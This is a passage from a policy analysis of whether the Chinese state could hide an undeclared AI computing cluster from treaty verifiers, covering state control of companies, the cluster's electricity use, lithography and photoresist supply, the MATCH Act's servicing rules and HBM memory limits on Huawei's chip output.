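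Article 18 of the Company Law also provides for Communist Party organizations in companies and requires the companies to give them the "necessary conditions" for their activities. Under Article 170, the Party organization in a state-funded company also discusses major business decisions. Huawei says its Party committee takes no part in running the business, but outsiders can't easily check this. At the least, the committee gives the Party direct contact with employees who have promised to follow Party discipline.

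The House Select Committee on the CCP goes further, arguing that all Chinese companies act at the Party's behest because the state either owns them or can retaliate against them. Everyday business doesn't fit this claim very well. Officials have encouraged companies to buy Huawei's chips, but ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, and its competitors still wanted Nvidia's. A report that ByteDance would order about $5.7 billion worth of Huawei chips in 2026 proved false, according to American Affairs. But declining to buy a chip is much safer than exposing a secret government program, so these companies' chip preferences are weak evidence that they would report a breach.

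### Data centers

A state that wanted to hide a cluster could choose among several kinds of data center operators. The most obedient would probably be the three national telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, because the central government controls them and the Party selects their leaders. China Telecom runs data centers and trains AI models, so it could combine several links in the supply chain under one management. According to American Affairs, it announced in January 2026 that it had trained an advanced model entirely on Huawei's hardware and software.

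Local governments are the next option. Many have built computing centers to attract technology companies. A national project called East Data, West Compute encourages this and steers data centers toward western regions with plenty of land and electricity. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) counted 14 national supercomputing centers, 633 large data centers and 60 AI computing centers in China in 2023, about 700 in total, so a new one would not look unusual.

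Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is almost exactly the size of the hidden cluster. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that in August the site held 81,000 H100-equivalents and had cost $6.4 billion. Another building, which Epoch AI expects to start operating in late December 2026, would bring the total to 104,000. Land clearing began in October 2023, so at Horinger's pace a project of this size takes about three years, during which many builders, officials and equipment suppliers could notice it.

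Nobody is trying to hide Horinger. In September 2026 a local government announced that one of its buildings had passed a completion filing, and Epoch AI used the announcement and satellite images to estimate when the building would open. Local officials could easily keep quiet about a secret site, but only if they knew it was meant to be secret.

Private companies also run very large clusters. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all own data centers, and the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model on 50,000 Chinese AI chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Some of these companies have foreign investors and business abroad, so outside governments have more power over them than over China Telecom. Alibaba's shares, for instance, trade in New York. The Chinese government also has power over these companies. A state investor holds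 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, a stake that comes with a board seat.

The Chinese government owns three telecom companies, so it could breach a treaty without involving the few relatively independent cloud companies, such as Alibaba. Alibaba could report a breach only if it were involved, and the government has no reason to take that risk. These cloud companies therefore barely raise the chance of exposure.

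### Electricity for the hidden cluster

Published figures for Huawei's systems make it possible to estimate the cluster's electricity needs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a power demand of 559 kilowatts for one CloudMatrix 384. The hidden cluster's 333 systems would therefore draw

333 × 559 kilowatts ≈ 186 megawatts.

Horinger provides a check from a real site. Its computers use an estimated 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 would need

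170 × (100,000 ÷ 81,000) ≈ 210 megawatts.

Neither figure includes power for cooling the building. If cooling and other losses add 20 to 30 percent, the site would draw roughly 220 to 270 megawatts. At a steady 250 megawatts, it would use about 2.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. China used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, so the site would account for about 0.02 percent of national demand. That is too little to detect in national statistics, but the site would be one of the largest electricity customers in most cities.

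Newer chips might not reduce the load. Epoch AI expects a later building at Horinger, with Ascend 950 chips, to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts. At that rate, the hidden cluster would need about 365 megawatts before cooling. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei's system uses 2.5 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's GB200 system, so a state that relies on its own chips has a larger load to conceal.

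Several offices would see this load, some of them years before the first chip arrived.

| Office | What it would see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial development and reform commission | The project's expected energy use | Before construction |
| Grid company's planning department | A request for a high-voltage connection and probably a new substation | Before or during construction |
| Grid control center | The load, almost minute by minute | During operation |
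| Grid company's billing department | Total consumption | Every month |
| Power plant operator, if the site has its own plant | Output and fuel use | During operation |

All of these offices would normally belong to the state. State Grid, which the central government owns, supplies most of the country, and China Southern Power Grid covers five southern provinces. Western Inner Mongolia, including Horinger, has a separate grid company owned by the regional government. State companies also own most of the large power plants.

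The amount of power the site draws would not by itself reveal its purpose, because an aluminum smelter can draw as much as a large AI cluster. A data center's load would differ from a smelter's in some ways, but to the grid company, an illegal AI laboratory would look much like an ordinary commercial data center. The government could also give the site a false name and tell the grid company not to ask about it.

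State Grid is unusual in having a lot to lose abroad. It owns all or part of electricity networks in several countries, including Brazil, Portugal and the Philippines. It therefore passes the test's question about outside power. Leniency still wouldn't work, because any assets a foreign government seized would belong to the Chinese state, the party committing the breach. The threat of seizure might discourage Beijing from building the cluster, but it could not give State Grid a reason to turn against its owner.

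### Does the Chinese state act as one?

Almost every line of control described so far leads to the government or the Party. But a government that controls hundreds of organizations may not be able to make them work together. If it cannot, the chance that a breach is exposed is no longer zero.

Appointments are good evidence that companies answer to a single authority. In November 2004 the authorities moved the leaders of the three competing telecom companies into one another's jobs. Shareholders of truly separate competitors would probably not have accepted this. If Potkin's source is right that SMEE's and Yuliangsheng's teams were transferred to Aishengna, officials can also put engineers from rival projects to work together. DIGITIMES also reported that experts at the level of the State Council, China's cabinet, were guiding the immersion lithography program.

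The government also controls much of the money and the permission to build. According to American Affairs, officials began informally telling chipmakers in late 2025 that at least half the tools in new factories should be Chinese. Officials typically rejected proposals that fell short, but were more flexible about advanced chips. Many manufacturers would have preferred to keep using better foreign machines.

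The same article also provides the most detailed evidence of conflict. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main planning agency, have backed Huawei as leader of the chip industry. The industry ministry, which oversees the Big Fund, thinks Huawei has too much influence and prefers to support a wider range of companies. Other firms resent Huawei for hiring away their engineers. The article relies heavily on unnamed industry insiders and openly opposes US export controls, but neither gives its author much reason to exaggerate divisions in China. If anything, a critic of the controls might stress how well China has responded to them.

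SMIC is the most important case because the hidden cluster would need its factories. Huawei wanted SMIC to make Huawei's most advanced designs on foreign machines. SMIC had to push those machines beyond their intended limits and, as a result, many of the chips were defective. SMIC had commercial reasons to resist, including demand from other chip designers. But American Affairs reports that SMIC "buckled under pressure" from the central authorities and gave Huawei most of its advanced capacity. SMIC kept a limited amount for smaller companies such as Biren and Moore Threads.

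SMIC's behavior looks more like obedience than resistance. It had its own interests, but it could not act on them when the leadership insisted. Huawei's decision to build its own factories in Shenzhen suggests it doesn't fully trust SMIC, or at least doesn't want to depend on it. But a more independent supplier might have refused Huawei altogether, as TSMC did after the US rules changed in 2020.

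Local governments also have their own aims. Shenzhen wants a return on its investment in SiCarrier. Before an exhibition in October 2025, a city official released a video promising a big surprise from SiCarrier, but the company disappointed the audience. A commentator accused the city and SiCarrier of exaggerating to raise the value of the company's shares, and censors left the criticism online. American Affairs also describes local officials resisting mergers that would move control of a company to another city.

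Corruption in the Big Fund shows another weakness, which is that a government can't correct disobedience it hasn't noticed. In 2022 the Party's discipline inspectors investigated the fund's president, and the fund has since been slow to hand out money because its officials fear further scandals. Managers of a hidden project could steal from it or lie about its progress for years. However, the officials who eventually uncovered this would report to the Party, which would have good reason to keep the project itself secret.

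One way to weigh this evidence is the *Copperweld* test of whether a parent can take full control when it wants to. The legal comparison is imperfect because the Chinese leadership doesn't own all of Huawei or SMIC, but the leadership can usually impose its will on a company when the matter is important enough and it is paying attention. A secret AI cluster would almost certainly meet both conditions. It is therefore reasonable to treat these organizations as one actor when considering a breach, even though they often act separately in ordinary business.

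### Why rivals leak but do not report

A hidden cluster would give officials and managers elsewhere in the system reasons to complain and ask questions. It would use up weeks of Huawei's chip production, so cloud companies might receive their chips late. SMIC might have to turn away other customers, and a province might lose electricity it had promised to a factory.

Most of these companies could gain more by complaining at home than abroad. A toolmaker that wants some of Huawei's funding has to persuade the NDRC or the Big Fund, because a foreign verifier can't give it their money. It might win a larger budget by showing that Huawei is wasting resources, but exposing the whole program to a foreign government could lead to sanctions that hurt its own ministry and city.

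A company could be willing to leak anonymously to a journalist but unwilling to report to the verifier, as some invented numbers illustrate. With the earlier gain of 30 for confessing first and the state's penalty of 200, reporting is worth 30 − 200r, where r is the probability that the state identifies the company. This is positive only if r is below 15 percent. A company that asks for leniency has to identify itself to the verifier, and if only three or four companies know about the cluster, the Chinese authorities could probably guess which one reported it. An anonymous leak brings no immunity, but it might embarrass a rival. If that is worth 10 and the chance of being caught is 2 percent, the leak is worth 10 − 4 = 6.

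Even very secret projects sometimes leak. In December 2025 Reuters described a program to build machines that print chips with extreme-ultraviolet light, a more advanced method than immersion DUV. According to Reuters, the program used false names and secure entry systems, yet people inside it still talked. American Affairs also drew on many conversations with people in the industry, most of whom it did not name.

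The authorities have tried to discourage such conversations. In 2024 the Chinese Semiconductor Industry Association advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners. In October 2025 the commerce ministry put TechInsights, the Canadian company that found TSMC's chip inside Huawei's processor, on its unreliable entity list. American Affairs links the decision to that finding. A Chinese company that gave TechInsights information would be more exposed than TechInsights itself, which is outside China.

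A leak can also be wrong, as the supposed ByteDance order was. Huawei's rivals and supporters both have reasons to distort how well it is doing. Even an accurate leak may be hard for a verifier to use, because a verifier investigating a breach would want to question the leaker, who would have good reason to stay hidden. Outside analysts can sometimes check part of a leak without the leaker's help. Tech Buzz China analyzed a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, discussed Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's own computing infrastructure, and the transcript had enough technical detail for analysts to check some of the claims against other data.

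## Which chipmaking machines, materials and software still come from abroad

SMIC would probably obey an order to make processors for a hidden cluster, but it would use Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and Beijing does not control those suppliers. They could report a breach only if China still needed them while it was under way and they saw evidence of it.

### How SMIC prints 7-nanometer chips

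A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, the foundry coats the wafer with photoresist and shines light onto it through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. The light changes the coating, and a chemical bath washes part of it away. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material underneath or deposit new material on top. The foundry repeats this dozens of times with different masks.

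The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one pass is about

k × λ ÷ NA.

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the quality of the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single pass. The most advanced DUV machines use light of 193 nanometers (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). In air, the best lenses reach an NA of about 0.93, which gives a limit of 52 nanometers. The water in an immersion machine raises the NA to 1.35 and lowers the limit to 36 nanometers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so the limit for an EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 is about 10 nanometers.

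"7-nanometer" is a label for a generation of chips, not a measurement of their wiring. The finest wires in such a chip repeat about every 40 nanometers. The narrowest lines and gaps an immersion machine can print in one pass are 36 nanometers each, so the wires can repeat only every 72 nanometers. But the machine can print every second wire, 80 nanometers apart, and then add the wires between them in another pass. SMIC uses this technique, called multipatterning, to make 7-nanometer chips without EUV.

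But each extra pass can ruin some of the chips. If each one ruined 1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, 30 extra passes would leave 74 percent intact. Losses like that would make it hard for a company to compete with TSMC on price, but a government making chips for a secret project might simply pay for more wafers.

### China's Dutch lithography machines

The Dutch company ASML had 98.7 percent of the world market for immersion lithography machines in 2024 and Nikon of Japan had the rest, according to figures in the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. No EUV machine has entered China since the United States pressed the Netherlands to block a sale in 2019, but China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometer chips to ASML machines that Chinese companies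 stockpiled before the export restrictions.

A rough calculation gives the number of machines that the hidden cluster would need. The cluster takes about 340,000 dies. Suppose that each wafer yields 30 working dies and goes through an immersion machine 40 times, and that the machine handles 150 wafers an hour, less than half the rate of ASML's current flagship. Then:

340,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 11,300 wafers

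11,300 × 40 ≈ 450,000 passes

450,000 ÷ 150 = 3,000 hours

That would take one machine about four months running nonstop, or eight months if it is idle half the time. Even if the work takes three times as long as estimated, two machines could finish it in a year. China therefore doesn't need to buy another lithography machine for a breach of this size.

Dutch rules still allow ASML to sell the NXT:1980Di, an immersion lithography machine that can make 7-nanometer chips, to certain Chinese plants, though not to SMIC's advanced ones. China provided roughly 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

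China relied on foreign sellers for the machines it already has, as it did for its stock of Samsung memory, but those purchases are complete. ASML's sales records could help a verifier estimate the total capacity of Chinese foundries, but not determine what they are making now.

### When Chinese machines could replace them

A June 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and The Substrate, a research publication, estimates when Chinese immersion machines will enter large-scale commercial use for 7-nanometer chips and when Chinese EUV machines will do so for 5-nanometer chips. ASML is almost the only company to have reached either stage, so the forecasters looked at how long each step took ASML and its customers, then added that time to a starting date in China.

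The forecasters compared China's progress in DUV machines with earlier progress abroad in two ways. First, they measured how long the whole industry took to develop. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7-nanometer production with immersion machines in 2018, 30 years later. China's SMEE began work in 2002, so the same interval leads to 2032. Second, they matched China's best machine to an old ASML one. They judged that Yuliangsheng's 28-nanometer prototype was, in 2025, about where ASML had been in 2007. From there, ASML took eight years to produce the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC took another three to use immersion machines for commercial 7-nanometer production.

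| Machine and method | Starting point in China | Years added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, whole industry | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 30 | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV, whole industry | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 27 | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, matching machines | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 8 to 11 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV, whole industry | National industrial plan, 2015 | 23 | 2038 |
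| EUV, whole industry | Huawei's push into chipmaking tools, 2021 | 23 | 2044 |
| EUV, matching machines | Prototype, 2025 | 12 to 14 | 2037 to 2039 |

The immersion dates cluster around 2035. The forecasters treat them as a baseline and list reasons to expect earlier or later dates. Chinese engineers could move faster because they can skip the approaches they know failed for ASML, hire its former employees, take apart its machines, steal its secrets and use AI tools that ASML didn't have. But Chinese foundries have been reluctant to use inferior domestic machines, and this could cause delays because new machines improve mainly through long use in a working factory. Many of the component makers also have little commercial experience.

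I would put more weight on the first set of reasons than the 2035 baseline does.

Faster progress seems more likely than slower, because the baseline comes from a period when nobody could copy a finished machine or use AI for much of the engineering.

In late July, The Information reported that China would build about five immersion machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and that the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong would receive the first ones. These are the Aishengna machines whose first deliveries DIGITIMES reported the same week. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted these deliveries with the June forecast, as if the forecast had been wrong by a decade.

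But the forecast concerned a different milestone. The new machines print 28-nanometer features in one pass, and the chipmakers are still testing them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* cites reports that they can reach 7 nanometers through multipatterning, but nobody has published their speed or how accurately they align one pass with the next. JP Morgan's analysts told investors that a few machines don't amount to reliable mass production. The deliveries also fit the forecasters' starting point fairly well. ASML began selling a comparable machine about two years after its 2007 systems, which would correspond to 2027 in China.

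To build a hidden cluster, China would need only a handful of machines that can print 7-nanometer chips, even if they were too slow and wasteful for commercial use. If each wafer gave only five working dies instead of 30, making the cluster's chips would take about 50 machine-months at the speed assumed earlier, with the machines idle half the time. Five machines could do that in ten months. China could have such machines years before 2035. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030.

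### Lenses, light sources and salvaged parts

A machine assembled in Shanghai can still depend on foreign parts. According to Stanciuc, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Yuliangsheng's immersion lithography machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, the German optics company. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both are true, Yuliangsheng didn't buy the lenses from Zeiss and perhaps got them from a dealer or an old ASML machine.

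Zeiss would then be essential to the machine but have nothing to report, because it wouldn't have known who had the lenses or which chips the machine printed. On the independence test's five questions, Zeiss passes on command, access and outside power, but fails on knowledge and timing.

China's EUV prototype relies on foreign parts. According to the AI Futures Project, which drew on reporting by Reuters, its builders salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others secondhand through intermediary companies that hid the buyer. They also used parts from Nikon and Canon. The prototype may contain parts from dozens of foreign companies that don't know it exists. About 100 recent graduates work on taking components apart and copying them. The machine produces EUV light but hasn't made a working chip.

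Salvaged lenses can't support a large industry, though. A toolmaker that builds a new machine with the lens from a working ASML immersion machine hasn't increased the total number of working machines. It could use spares and broken machines for a while, but building 20 machines a year would take 20 sets of lenses. China would eventually have to make its own lenses or find a supplier willing to sell them.

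Some suppliers still sell directly. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components of the new immersion machines come from Japan, and that delays in supplying them held production to about five machines in 2026. China currently depends on these suppliers only if it needs more machines than it already has. A Japanese component maker might learn that its customer builds lithography machines, but it would be at least two steps away from the foundry and three from the hidden cluster.

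The light source is more likely to require a continuing relationship with a supplier. The main supplier, the American company Cymer, has belonged to ASML since 2013, and Gigaphoton of Japan also makes lasers for DUV machines. The laser's discharge chamber wears out with use, so a foundry has to keep replacing it. A supplier that tracked these replacements could estimate how heavily each machine was being used. The estimate would cover every chip the machine printed, including phone processors as well as AI chips.

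Two Chinese teams have developed EUV light sources that fall short of commercial levels. Tom's Hardware reports that one team's source turns 3.42 percent of its laser energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs roughly 5.5 percent. The other team's source, in Harbin, has reached about 100 watts, compared with around 600 for ASML's production sources.

### Other machines in the factory

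China has had more success with the machines that process wafers before and after lithography. Its foundries bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic companies in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware.

| Equipment | What it does | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese share of purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
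| Etching and deposition | Removes or adds thin layers of material | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Over 40% |
| Metrology | Measures the pattern and finds defects | KLA | 25% |
| Lithography | Prints the pattern | ASML, Nikon, Canon | 18% |

The lithography figure looks high for a country that has only just delivered its first immersion machines, but most of the Chinese sales were of machines for older chips and for packaging. The other two figures also cover factories of every kind, so the Chinese share on SMIC's most advanced lines is probably lower. And they count only one year's purchases. A factory that bought 10 percent of its tools from Chinese suppliers in 2022 still has the foreign tools it bought that year.

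Naura, a Beijing toolmaker, is now the world's fifth-largest chip equipment company by sales. But in March 2026 its leaders joined the heads of two other Chinese companies and a founder of SMIC in calling the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

Foreign etching and deposition machines regularly need new parts, so a factory that already owns them still depends on their makers. The makers can see how many parts the factory uses, but they learn little from this about whether it makes AI processors, because an etching machine treats those wafers much like any others. Metrology machines take detailed pictures of the pattern on a wafer, and someone who could study them might recognize a large AI processor. However, the foundry controls the pictures, and a repair technician may not need them.

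American companies also have less contact with these factories than one might expect from their sales. Since October 2022, US rules have required American citizens and companies to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China. Engineers inside such a factory are now most likely to be Dutch, Japanese or Chinese.

### Photoresist

Photoresist is probably the clearest example of China's current dependence on foreign suppliers. Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of the photoresist for the two main types of DUV machine, according to the AI Futures Project. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives the same figure for the photoresist used in immersion machines. Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, supply most of the rest.

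A state could buy a ten-year supply of lenses or memory chips, but photoresist spoils. Manufacturers typically guarantee it for months rather than years, even in cold storage. A foundry can use photoresist past its guarantee date by testing old batches and accepting more defects, but it can't safely stockpile enough for a long program.

The hidden cluster would need very little of it, though. At 2 milliliters for each of the 450,000 passes, SMIC would use

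450,000 × 2 milliliters = 900 liters,

which would fit in five ordinary oil drums. A foundry could set this amount aside from its normal deliveries over a few months, and the seller would see no unusual order. It could also print all the wafers within the shelf life of a single purchase, which would turn the current dependence into a past one before the cluster was even running.

Japan could stop China from making advanced chips by refusing to sell it photoresist, at least until Chinese companies learned to make their own. But the Japanese sellers would be among the last to learn of a treaty breach.

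### Chip-design software

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange a processor's billions of transistors and check that the circuit will work before a foundry prints it. The leading suppliers are the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, an American-based division of the German company Siemens. Empyrean is the best-known Chinese supplier, and its head was one of the executives who called China's tool industry weak. The national chip fund is directing part of its latest $47.5 billion round toward EDA as well as lithography.

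Market shares for design software are harder to find than those for machines, but they matter less here. A state could build the hidden cluster from a processor that Huawei has already designed. Once the foundry has the finished files and a set of masks, it can print the same design as many times as it likes. Such a cluster would no longer depend on design software, whoever supplied it.

To design a new processor, the state would need the design software again, but it might not need the supplier. Engineers can run a copy on computers with no outside connection, so the supplier couldn't see the design and might not know the copy was in use. If the engineers asked for help with a problem, a support specialist who saw the files could tell an AI processor from a phone chip. But Huawei designs AI processors openly, so seeing another one wouldn't be evidence of a secret cluster.

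### The MATCH Act and foreign service engineers

Among an advanced Chinese foundry's suppliers, the company that services its lithography machines has the best chance of seeing inside. These machines must align patterns to within a few nanometers, and they drift, wear and break. ASML's engineers install and calibrate them, replace parts and update the software.

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill before the US Congress, could end much of this work. It would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they declined, the United States would apply its own rules to their machines. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), the lead sponsor in the Senate, the bill would ban selling and servicing the most important tools and place tighter restrictions on five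 Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC.

Lawmakers have since softened the servicing provision. In April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) replaced a ban with a license requirement. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators later settled on similar terms, under which ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. How strict the requirement would be depends on how often officials granted permission.

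As of early December, the bill was not law. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to add it to the annual defense bill. But Senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and might slip to the following year, as IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on December 8. The Dutch trade minister was traveling to Washington that week to argue against it. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the Dutch government had already called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to the estimate in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

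Supporters expect the bill to seriously damage Chinese chipmaking. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) argues that the machines need constant maintenance by the engineers who build them, and that ending that maintenance could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. FDD Action is an advocacy group campaigning for the bill, so its estimate may be optimistic. Chinese factories have been preparing for a cutoff, and Tom's Hardware reports that they already use independent repair engineers and gray-market parts to keep older ASML machines running.

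The House text would also make that harder, because it covers remote help and training as well as visits, and extends the restrictions to factories that belong to Chinese toolmakers. A Japanese company that now sells components for Aishengna's machines could lose that business, though gray-market dealers would presumably be less likely to comply.

The bill would slow Chinese chip production, but it would also remove a possible witness for verifiers, a drawback its supporters don't discuss. A foreign engineer who services a machine at SMIC is one of the few people in the building with an employer outside China. If the engineer leaves, a Chinese repair company takes over, and the state can order its employees to keep quiet.

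### Could a service engineer recognize a breach?

A lithography machine records how many wafers it has exposed, how well the passes line up and which errors have occurred. An engineer diagnosing a fault might need some of these records, which could show that the foundry was using multipatterning and therefore making advanced chips. The layout of the exposures might also reveal the size of each die. A big AI processor fills most of the area the machine exposes at once, while several phone processors fit into the same space.

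None of this would be suspicious at a foundry that openly makes Huawei's AI processors. The engineer would have to know that some of those processors were going to an undeclared site, which the machine doesn't record. If an AI agreement required the foundry to declare its production, comparing that figure with the wafer count could help. But if the foundry processed 20,000 advanced wafers a month, the hidden cluster's 11,300 would be less than 5 percent of the yearly total of 240,000, and an engineer who saw only a few machines on occasional visits would probably miss the difference.

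A secret foundry would be much easier to notice than secret production at an existing one. If the state moved ASML machines to an undeclared building and asked ASML to install them, the company would learn the address. A state trying to hide a cluster can avoid this by using the foundries it already has, where the engineers expect to see AI chips.

ASML employs many of its field engineers locally, and they are in a different position from its managers in the Netherlands.

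| Question | Managers and specialists in the Netherlands | Field engineers living in China |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | See service records, orders for parts and some machine data | See the factory and the machine, but usually not where the chips go |
| Command | Outside Chinese control | Work for a Dutch company but must obey Chinese law |
| Access | Can contact a verifier safely | Could face prosecution or be unable to leave |
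| Outside power | Dutch and US authorities can punish or reward them | Foreign authorities have little power over them |
| Timing | Involved for as long as ASML provides service | Involved for as long as ASML provides service |

The people who could report safely may know less than those who couldn't. ASML could partly make up for this by sending machine records to the Netherlands, where specialists could compare data from several factories. But Chinese foundries guard such data closely, and one with something to hide could refuse to share it.

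If ASML's staff had a 5 percent chance of recognizing the breach and a 40 percent chance of reporting it once they did, the chance of exposure through ASML would be only 2 percent. These figures are invented for illustration. The MATCH Act would remove most of that 2 percent chance.

Losing ASML's help wouldn't do much to prevent this breach either. Suppose the foundry has 30 immersion machines and, without that help, loses a fifth of its remaining capacity each year. After three years it would have about half left, equivalent to 15 machines. Making the cluster's chips takes about eight machine-months, which is 2 percent of a year's work for 30 machines and 4 percent for 15. The foundry would have to turn away more of its other customers, but it could still make the chips.

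But a breach involving a cluster ten times the size would take over 40 percent of the weakened foundry's annual output, and the loss of servicing could delay it considerably. Foreign engineers might also be more likely to notice production on that scale, though they still wouldn't know where the chips went. These figures support restricting service more than keeping the engineers as witnesses, at least if the aim is to limit how many AI chips China can make.

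US officials could license ASML to service a machine on the condition that it records how many wafers the machine has exposed since the last visit and reports the number to a verifier. A foundry that refused would lose the service. The count wouldn't reveal a hidden cluster by itself, but it would be harder to falsify than a written declaration from SMIC. The condition would be useful only while Chinese foundries preferred ASML's engineers to their own, and each year of restrictions gives them more reason to train replacements.

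## How many AI chips China can make without foreign memory or stockpiled parts

SMIC could make the processors for a hidden cluster within months, on machines it already owns. China has more trouble making the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that is packaged with them. Much of Huawei's output so far has used HBM from South Korea, and Chinese companies are only starting to produce their own. Their capacity determines whether the state could build the cluster without foreign memory, and how many other Chinese customers would not get enough if it did.

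### Why memory limits Huawei's output

An AI processor does arithmetic on numbers held in memory, and it sits idle when they arrive too slowly. A chip running a language model, for example, has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, each time it produces a new piece of text. If the chip holds 80 gigabytes of weights, it can read them 20 times a second with memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, and 50 times a second with memory that delivers 4 terabytes. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reaches these speeds by stacking memory dies and connecting them to the processor through thousands of tiny wires.

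The stacks are hard to make because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. CXMT is about to start producing HBM3E stacks, and only 20 to 30 percent of its output is usable, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). The figure for SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, is about 70 percent. If a stack has eight layers and works only when every layer does, a 25 percent yield means that each layer succeeds 84 percent of the time, and a 70 percent yield means 96 percent. Fairly small improvements in each layer could therefore almost triple CXMT's usable output.

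SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 Ascend 910Cs, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). McGuire cites this estimate, among several others, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

Huawei seems to have designed its 2026 chips around the memory shortage. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of the company's rotating chairmen, announced two versions of the Ascend 950 that share the same processor. The 950DT has fast memory and is meant for training models and generating their answers. The 950PR has memory less than half as fast and is meant mainly for "prefill", the step in which a model processes a prompt before answering it. Prefill does more arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory than answer generation does, so slow memory limits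 it less.

Xu called both kinds of memory HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR, because in a picture that supposedly shows the chip, the memory is too far from the processor to be HBM. It thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities. If so, Huawei can make the 950PR without HBM.

The processor dies also shrank, from about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, and at a defect rate that Epoch AI uses as an illustration, about 35 percent of the smaller dies would work, compared with 18 percent of the larger ones. But a 950 has only about half the computing power of an H100, while a 910C has about 79 percent.

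### Where the memory for 2026 comes from

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the memory Huawei can get from each source and matching it to the chips it fits. Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend units, which total 880,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying the number of each kind of chip by its rating in H100-equivalents gives that chip's share of the total.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
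|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

So about 57 percent of the computing power could come from chips with Chinese memory, but only 14 percent from chips with Chinese HBM.

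The 910C figure starts from the 13 million stacks of foreign HBM that Chinese firms bought before the US controls of December 2024. Epoch AI assumes Huawei received 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million. The chips Huawei finished by the end of 2025 would contain about 6.1 million stacks, and making them would have used 7.6 million if a fifth of the chips failed during assembly. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 910Cs at a similar failure rate. Smuggled memory accounts for the other 150,000 910Cs.

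Small changes to these assumptions make a large difference to the result. Based on the 11.4 million Samsung stacks that Patel and colleagues counted, the leftover stock would be enough for only about 150,000 910Cs. If Huawei received all 13 million, the leftover stock would be enough for 540,000.

A teardown of Huawei's 910C showed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung or SK Hynix beside the TSMC dies, which supports the view that the chip relies on foreign parts. Most of the stockpiled HBM is an older type that doesn't fit Huawei's newer training chip, the 950DT.

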